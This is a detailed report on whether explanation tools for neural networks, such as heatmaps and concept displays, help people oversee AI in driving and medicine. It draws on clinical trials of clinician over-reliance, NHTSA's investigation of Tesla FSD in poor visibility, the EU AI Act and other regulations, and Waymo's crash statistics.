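In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers took the cone away and the car still stopped, which refuted the driver's theory but could not explain the stops. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Tomov writes that this explanation helped the researchers predict the fault and eventually fix it.

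In the third test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But the display indicated that the planner was not using the cyclist in its decisions, and the driver became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis supported this caution. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency system had stopped the car when it got too close.

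Throughout this test, the screen in a robotaxi, which draws the surrounding road users as simple shapes, would have shown a cyclist in the right place. Neither the screen nor the car's stopping would have given any sign of a fault, whereas anyone could see that something was wrong in the test with the cone. The driver therefore had much more to gain here from seeing what the planner was using.

But a simpler tool might have been enough. A light showing that the emergency system had applied the brakes would also have warned the driver, without access to the network's internal activity. CW-Net's advantage is that it could in principle show the problem before the emergency system had to act.

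### From the track to the public

The preprint also reports an online study of 120 people that tested whether CW-Net's explanations corrected mistaken beliefs about the car. Average agreement with the wrong explanation of its behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 without it. The published version may use different or additional studies. MIT News describes online simulations based on real driving in Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

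Better predictions are a benefit, but they do not necessarily make driving safer. The participants gave ratings and did not have to take over from a car in time. Tempe crash investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. A driver who uses one of those seconds to read a list of concepts might do worse than one who watches the road. The studies also covered only a few road situations, so they give little idea of how often the display would help over a year of driving.

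Another limit is the accuracy of the concepts. In the preprint, their precision (the share of a concept's appearances on the display that are correct) was 23%, and their recall (the share of its real occurrences that the display shows) was 77%. At these rates, if a vehicle is standing ahead in 100 scenes, the display would show that concept in 77 of them and in about 258 scenes where no vehicle is standing ahead.

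Some of these errors do not count against CW-Net as an explanation. In the cone test, the display showed a stopped vehicle that was not there, but it correctly showed what the planner was representing. If the planner often represents things that do not exist, a faithful display should show them. But a driver who checks the road and finds nothing there three times out of four may soon stop paying attention to the display.

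The concept for cyclists had a precision of 0.00, which makes the most impressive test harder to interpret. When "close to cyclist" fails to appear, the planner may have ignored the cyclist, or the concept layer may have failed to pick out a cyclist that earlier layers represented. The later analysis confirmed that the chosen trajectory was dangerous, but without it a driver would have had little reason to rely on this concept.

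### Heatmaps and a biased model

Medicine has larger trials, and some test directly whether explanations protect people from a faulty network. In one published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

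The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers deliberately used a biased model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one version that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heatmaps of the X-rays. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as signs of low bone density in the oldest patients.

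The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. With the models, their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians were about 2 points more accurate when they saw heatmaps, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that heatmaps gave some protection. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

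Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had chosen heatmaps that would be obviously wrong, focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. One possible reason clinicians did not notice is that they did not know how to read a heatmap. Few would have learned that a bright patch over the bones is a reason to distrust a finding in the lungs.

The clinicians also had little chance to notice a pattern. Each saw only three patients with biased predictions, and a shortcut may become obvious only across many heatmaps, as the blue strips in the aeroplane photographs did. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants were not imaging specialists. The participants might also have taken more care with real patients than they did in a web survey.

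A smaller survey suggests that physicians value explanations that do not reliably keep them from trusting false diagnoses. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, questioned 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. When the researchers included false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them, across all the kinds of explanation tested.

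### Dermatologists and melanoma

These results might be due to heatmaps, which show where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that this encourages confirmation bias. A dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the network used it, although the network might have used a ruler or a pen mark in the same place.

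The researchers' own software checks a magnified photograph of a mole for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then displays these characteristics in words and outlines where it found them. They trained it on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had diagnosed and annotated.

In the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles in three phases: alone, with the software's diagnosis, and with its diagnosis and explanation. The software's diagnosis raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The last two phases compare as follows (accuracy here gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight):

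| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the software | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the software when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Of these three changes, only the rise in overall agreement was statistically significant. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, but it was no sign that clinicians had become better at judging when to trust the software. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the software's decisions rose by about 18%. A developer who measured only confidence and trust would have considered the explanations a clear success.

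The trust scores provide a more direct test of calibration, because the software showed how certain it was along with the explanations. Average trust was 6.95 for diagnoses with high certainty and 6.96 for those with low certainty, so showing that a diagnosis was doubtful had no visible effect on trust. Trust depended far more on whether the clinicians already agreed with the diagnosis. Over both phases, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not.

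A second trial by much the same team had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the software's diagnosis and then with explanations added. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain of about one correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

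The researchers suggest several reasons for the change. This time the dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. The software was more accurate. It also showed only its most certain explanation, whereas the earlier version showed every characteristic it detected, even doubtful ones. If the last reason is right, developers can improve an explanation by leaving out the doubtful characteristics.

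But every dermatologist saw the images without explanations first, so part of the improvement could come from seeing them a second time. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors remember few medical images, although the evidence they cite comes from radiology. The trial had no group that saw the images twice without explanations, so it can't rule this out. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM heatmaps appeared to raise radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter, but there were only three radiologists, and they too always read the scans without heatmaps first.

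### What the other clinical studies found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. These are their counts for four of the outcomes that studies measured explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
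| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against wrong AI output | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Very few studies measured the last outcome, which calibrated trust depends on heavily. The positive results on the other outcomes also need caution, because about two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

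Several of the more careful studies found no benefit from heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and when heatmaps led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate network with Grad-CAM heatmaps on patients' chest X-rays during their normal work, and it did not change their diagnoses. An experiment with 92 radiologists tested over-reliance directly. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though people had designed these explanations by hand instead of generating them from a network.

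More detailed explanations can do harm. When researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly elaborate explanations of breast cancer predictions, the clinicians understood them less well, trusted the software no more and diagnosed less accurately than with the simplest version.

In Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, explanations had no significant benefit on average, but their effect varied widely between clinicians. The network's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, which was also not a significant change. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

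Neither age, experience nor attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved, which suggests that people can sometimes tell whether an explanation is useful to them. But ten people are too few to establish this, and Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors' opinions of explanations did not predict how they used them.

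### Experiments with the general public

Doctors bring their own knowledge to an image, so experiments with ordinary photographs can show more clearly what people learn from the explanation itself. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues published a set of such experiments, called HIVE, which tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps, with nearly 1,000 online participants. The explanations led people to believe predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and participants could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

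In the same year, Julien Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped people predict a network's answers for new images. The heatmaps helped when a network told huskies from wolves by the background, but not when it had to distinguish two similar ImageNet categories. This is probably because a heatmap can show people that a network is unexpectedly relying on the snow behind a wolf, but when a network confuses two similar animals, the heatmap highlights the animal whether the answer is right or wrong.

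The biased models in Jabbour's trial seem to contradict this, since clinicians followed them even though their heatmaps also highlighted the wrong place. But Colin's participants saw many examples and were trying to work out how the network behaved, while Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing a patient and considered the heatmap alongside the symptoms and blood tests.

### Why the results differ

The kind of explanation probably accounts for part of the variation. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would change the network's answer. They found promising results for explanations based on named concepts. Studies of prostate scans allow a fairly close comparison. In one, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study found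 that such heatmaps did not improve detection. In a third study, an interactive display of concepts improved understanding, trust and scoring accuracy.

There is still little evidence about which kinds of explanation work best. The concept study of prostate scans had seven participants. The largest study of altered images had 118, but they were not experts. Nicolson and colleagues also used explanations based on examples, comparing parts of each ultrasound image with parts of training images, and found no significant benefit. In an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, explanations that pointed to features of the image itself led to higher accuracy than explanations based on typical cases, according to the summary in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025).

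How easily a person can check an explanation may matter as much as its format. When CW-Net's display named a stopped vehicle, the safety driver could see at a glance that the road was empty. The researchers could also move the cone and rerun the test. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has black dots at its edge can check for the dots, but may not know whether the mole is a melanoma until after a biopsy. The explanation can correctly describe the mole even when the diagnosis is wrong.

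Explanations of uncertainty have the same problem. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small study in which five medical experts classified images of blood cells. When the experts saw the model's uncertainty as a score, they still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty then moved their confidence in the right direction when the model was right and certain, or wrong and uncertain. The study reports no such improvement when the model was wrong but certain, which is when a person most needs a warning.

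*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring. The emergency physicians who ignored their heatmaps were at work, whereas people in most experiments had no patients waiting. Nicolson and colleagues, however, found that explanations did not significantly slow their participants, who took 19.6 seconds per image with them and 17.2 without. Either time would be acceptable in a clinic, but a driver has far less time to decide.

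Studies conflict on whether explanations help novices more than experts. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. Chanda and colleagues' 2024 trial found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, and clinicians who rarely examined moles under magnification did worse with explanations than without. The 2025 trial found no relationship with experience. The 2024 trial asked how regularly clinicians used this method, while the 2025 trial asked how many years they had worked as dermatologists, which may explain part of the conflict. Novices may also have more to learn from an explanation but be less able to notice that it is wrong, in which case the outcome would depend on how often the software makes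 mistakes.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Participants in the CW-Net study rated explanations of a car's behaviour, while clinicians in most of the medical trials made diagnoses. People may understand a machine better without making better decisions with it, or the reverse. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood the explanations, so even a sincere report of understanding is weak evidence of it.

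### Making people think before they agree

Some researchers have changed how users review the software's answer as well as the picture they see. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review gave clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and their trust became better calibrated and their diagnoses more accurate. Another presented similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Only these two of the six studies that explicitly tested protection against wrong output had positive results, and they had 10 and 16 participants. Both designs make it harder to accept the software's answer without comparing alternatives. Other experiments have reduced over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes users stop and think before they accept the software's advice.

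A different approach is to withhold the predictions most likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Some worked alone, some saw all of an AI model's predictions, and some saw the predictions with the potentially harmful ones removed. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage from over-reliance overall, but clinicians missed the condition in more of the patients who had it. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, with some errors added to imitate an imperfect system. A hospital would not have those diagnoses in advance, so it would need another way to identify the doubtful predictions.

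## What do regulators and accident investigators ask for, and what could these tools give them?

Crash investigators can spend months on a few seconds of driving and can legally demand a company's records, advantages that doctors and safety drivers lack. If pictures of a network's workings help anyone outside the company that built it, they should help these investigators. The US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility is a good case to examine, because the software relies only on cameras to detect its surroundings and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has published its questions.

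### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for software that steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. When Tesla began switching its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see properly.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By 18 March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, one fatal and one with an injury. That day it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could form the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million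 vehicles, according to its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The earlier stage covered 2.4 million, and the increase comes partly from adding the 2025 and 2026 models.

In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no warning until just before impact. The agency also learned of more crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers. In each of these, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the earlier stage, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

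The engineering analysis was still under way in August 2026. On 2 July NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of the answers, including the one about records of individual crashes.

### Evidence that comes from the manufacturer

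Much of what NHTSA knows about these crashes comes from Tesla. The company analysed the nine incidents itself and concluded that an update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

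No one outside Tesla knows how many similar crashes there were, either. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators point out that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits data from the car, so Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing. They also object that Tesla's public safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of it, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, it would belong in the federal reports but not in Tesla's statistics.

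In the July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the logs and video of each crash (with and without annotations), a simulated recreation of what the driver's screen would have displayed, and a drawing of the path the car planned to take among the other road users. The agency also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, what confidence value triggers an alert, and how many images of fog, glare and dust the developers used to train and test the parts that detect poor visibility. Finally, it requests ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the system.

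Many of the other requests concern people's decisions and statements. In 2024, for instance, Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks why. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including one that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Another request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects to Tesla's decision to remove radar.

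### What the network's internal records could add

NHTSA did not ask for heatmaps or stored activations, so their value to this investigation is a matter of analysis. The simplest useful record would be the degradation detector's own output. Suppose the detector produces a score between 0 and 1 and warns the driver when the score reaches 0.8. Two invented crashes might leave these records:

| Seconds before impact | Score in low sun | Score in fog |
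|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Neither driver had a useful warning, but the faults are different. In low sun the detector responded, and a threshold of 0.6 would have warned the driver four seconds before impact, though it would also have caused more false alarms. In fog no sensible threshold would have helped, and the developers probably need more training images of fog. NHTSA comes close to asking which fault occurred when it asks about confidence values, thresholds and training data. A log of one number is enough to tell the two faults apart, without a picture of the network's workings.

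A missed vehicle is harder to explain, especially if the software has no readable list of detected objects, but the network's activations could help. An engineer could take recordings in which the position of every vehicle is known and train a simple classifier for each layer to tell from its activations whether a vehicle is ahead. The engineer could then run the classifiers on the activations from the crash. If they found the vehicle in the early layers but not in the later ones, that would suggest that the network picked it up and then discarded it. If they found it in every layer, the fault would more likely lie in how the software chose its path.

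There are two difficulties with this. Grant and colleagues' robots carried information in their activations that did not guide their movements, so a vehicle that a classifier can read from the activations may not have influenced the driving. Glare could also make the classifiers themselves fail, so an engineer would first have to test them on other glare recordings known to include a vehicle.

Heatmaps suit this case less well because they explain an output, and in several of these crashes the problem is a missing output. Software can still produce a heatmap for a low "vehicle" score, and it might highlight the sun. But that could mean either that the glare lowered the score or that the network processed the bright area and detected no vehicle there. The map could also misrepresent what the network computed. Editing the recording would be more informative. If an engineer reduces the glare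 and the vehicle appears in the output, while equal changes elsewhere in the image have no effect, the glare is very likely the cause.

Sometimes the information is not in the image. A camera that records brightness from 0 to 255 stores 255 for everything brighter than its limit. If a white lorry and the sky behind it would have measured 300 and 340, both become 255 and the lorry's edge vanishes. No analysis of the network can recover it. Tesla has publicly claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether this would have improved detection in each crash. Answering that requires the sensor's original measurements. A heatmap of the camera network also cannot show whether radar would have detected the lorry.

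Internal records might help with the under-reporting. Embeddings of similar scenes tend to lie close together, so Tesla could search its stored video for scenes resembling those in the nine crashes, even where nobody had labelled them "glare" or "dust". The search would find only events that the cars had recorded and transmitted, and Tesla would still need the logs to tell whether FSD was engaged.

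### Replaying a crash

Storing every activation would take a lot of storage. The smallest vision transformer that Google's team described produces 197 embeddings of 768 numbers in each of 12 layers, or about 1.8 million activations per image. If each activation took two bytes, a car with eight cameras each taking 30 images a second would generate about 870 megabytes a second. The 15 seconds before a crash, the period NHTSA uses in its request, would take up 13 gigabytes.

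Keeping the camera data and recomputing the rest takes less storage than recording the network's activations. With the same weights, surrounding software and input, an engineer can run the network again and produce the activations or heatmaps an investigation needs. But driving software usually combines information from successive images, so the recording has to start early enough to reconstruct what the software had retained from earlier images. Compressed video may also differ from what the network received, and Ramos and colleagues' work on compression traces is a reason not to assume the difference is harmless.

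For this reason, a replay needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence. The car should log a few outputs as it drives, such as its planned path and the degradation score. If the replay reproduces them, its activations are probably close to those at the time of the crash. If the car logged a path straight ahead but the replay steers left, a heatmap from the replay won't explain the crash. Investigators in the Tempe case could work from logged labels and paths without a replay, which is a reason to log readable outputs wherever the software has them.

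### Who would hold the records?

A replay requires the weights of the exact version that was driving, and companies guard these closely. Tesla may upload two copies of its answers to NHTSA, a complete one for the agency and a redacted one for the public. The senators' letter describes Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts crash details in its federal reports.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025. Two Teslas, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live freeway lanes with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles ran into them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version, calling them confidential business information. Information is also withheld in Europe, where the Dutch vehicle regulator approved the supervised version of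 FSD in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

If companies withhold even the software version, they are unlikely to publish activations. A regulator could see them in confidence, but a picture supplied by the manufacturer would be limited evidence, because the company could choose the method and image that suit it. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations display almost anything. The regulator would do better to run the analysis itself or have an independent laboratory run it. Failing that, it could choose the recordings and edits, keep back some cases whose answers it already knows, and require Tesla to return every result.

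NHTSA may not need these tools to act. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency's main power is to order a recall for a safety defect. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect from a significant number of failures without showing their cause. Under that standard, NHTSA could pursue a recall over late warnings without learning what happened inside the network. The cause matters more when Tesla proposes a remedy. An update might work in the conditions of the recorded crashes but fail in slightly different glare, and knowing what the network responds to would help the agency choose further tests.

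### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law is more explicit about explanation. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and limits and, where applicable, any technical ability it has to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

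Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account where they are available. A manufacturer could plausibly comply with a clear score, honest instructions and a stop button. Neither article requires a heatmap or any other view of internal processing.

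Advocates of interpretability often cite Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision about someone, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could do so by stating that software scored an application, that low income was the main reason for the refusal and that an employee confirmed it. The right covers systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, such as employment and credit. Software that reads X-rays usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so it generally falls outside Article 86. A pedestrian hit by a car that failed to brake could not rely on the article either.

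The main requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, including medical devices. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86, which is outside the chapter containing the high-risk requirements but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

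The act does more for inspectors than for users. An independent body assessing a medical device can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters (the weights), if every other reasonable way of checking compliance has proved insufficient. With the weights, the inspector could in principle run any of the tools described earlier, though the act does not require any particular method.

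### Cars and aircraft have their own rules

Nearly all of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law, under which an authority approves a model before sale. Instead, the act amends the vehicle regulations listed in its full title, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. That may eventually bring in something like Article 13, but it gives drivers and crash victims no rule they can invoke today.

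The detailed rules come largely from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations many countries outside North America apply. Regulation 171, under which the Dutch authority approved FSD, covers systems that a driver must supervise. Manufacturers must document the system's limits, monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and report safety-critical events after the system goes on sale. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It requires a device that records the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision.

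Such a recorder can show who was driving at the moment of impact, which matters for liability. It cannot show why the system missed a vehicle, because the regulation does not require it to store camera images, detected objects or the network's activations. Regulators can inspect confidential design documents, but those describe how the system should work in general.

In guidance from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in enough detail and at the right time. EASA treats the needs of engineers, certifiers and investigators separately from those of pilots and controllers. A pilot landing an aircraft might need only a runway outline and a confidence level, whereas an engineer might need to know which part of the image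 produced the outline.

EASA's guidance expects an applicant to work out who needs an explanation and of what, then choose methods that meet those needs. It also expects a way to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring the tools in question, although EASA does not prescribe heatmaps, and recorded inputs and outputs might be enough for some systems. The guidance is non-binding and covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act also changes the main aviation safety regulation.

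### Medical devices in the United States

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles for the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how clearly a developer communicates a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if its network has no explainable logic. Most of the recommended information covers topics such as which patients the training data represented, how the device performs in different groups, and where it is likely to fail. Draft guidance from January 2025 takes a similar approach to labelling AI-enabled devices.

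American law gives developers one incentive to let doctors examine their software's reasoning. Since 2016, some programs that advise health professionals have been exempt from regulation as medical devices if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that lists the blood results and the published guideline behind its advice might qualify. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so a radiology network remains a regulated device however good its explanations are.

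## Could testing, simpler models or written explanations do the job instead?

Most of the rules for cars and medical devices let a manufacturer show that a system works without explaining how. Several critics of explanation tools agree with this approach and think developers should put their effort into trials instead of heatmaps. Others would replace the opaque network with one that people can understand, add a simpler safety system alongside it, or have the network state its reasons in words.

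### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can use medical software without an explanation of how it works, as they do with some drugs, if careful trials show that it is effective. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London also thought that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false.

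Accuracy also matters directly to patients. If an opaque network finds 93 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 88, a hospital that chooses the readable one misses five more cancers in every 100. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring a benefit that makes up for such losses. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot assure a doctor that software is right about a particular patient, and that thorough validation on varied groups of patients is a better basis for trust.

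The two sides disagree about a well-known case that involved patients' records rather than images. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that models trained to predict death from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A test on held-back records would have confirmed the rule, but using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Caruana's team preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the rule.

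London replied that the model accurately predicted who dies under the usual care, which was the question the data could answer, and that hospitals should use software only for decisions it has been validated for. A trial of sending home patients the model rated low-risk would have exposed the problem, but only by harming some of them, whereas reading the model exposed it without a trial.

The comparison with aspirin is also weaker for software that changes, because a trial of one version does not cover the next. London accepts this and recommends testing on several data sets and checking accuracy again after deployment. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

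### What 271 million miles can show

Robotaxis do act on their own, so their safety records are a good test of how far validation can go. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
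|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row implies about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and the company publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

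Crash records can also help show where to look for weaknesses. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so the Waymo car may have been the one hit in many of the rear-end crashes.

A city that wants to know whether the service injures fewer people than human drivers do can learn more from this evidence than from any heatmap. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to assess them separately, which is consistent with how many miles it takes to measure rare events.

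The record also pools all the software versions. Waymo says dividing the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions, but pooling can hide a worse version. Suppose a fleet drives 260 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, then 10 million miles with new software that has 1.2 per million. The combined rate is (156 + 12) / 270 = 0.62, barely above the old rate, even though the new software's rate is twice as high. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each new version before release.

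Waymo's injury record misses some faults because it counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, where the cars drove into closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on too early. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. The NTSB is examining further cases in Austin from January 2026. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that in November NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after it. A car can illegally pass many school buses before it hits a child, and none of those earlier violations would appear in its injury record.

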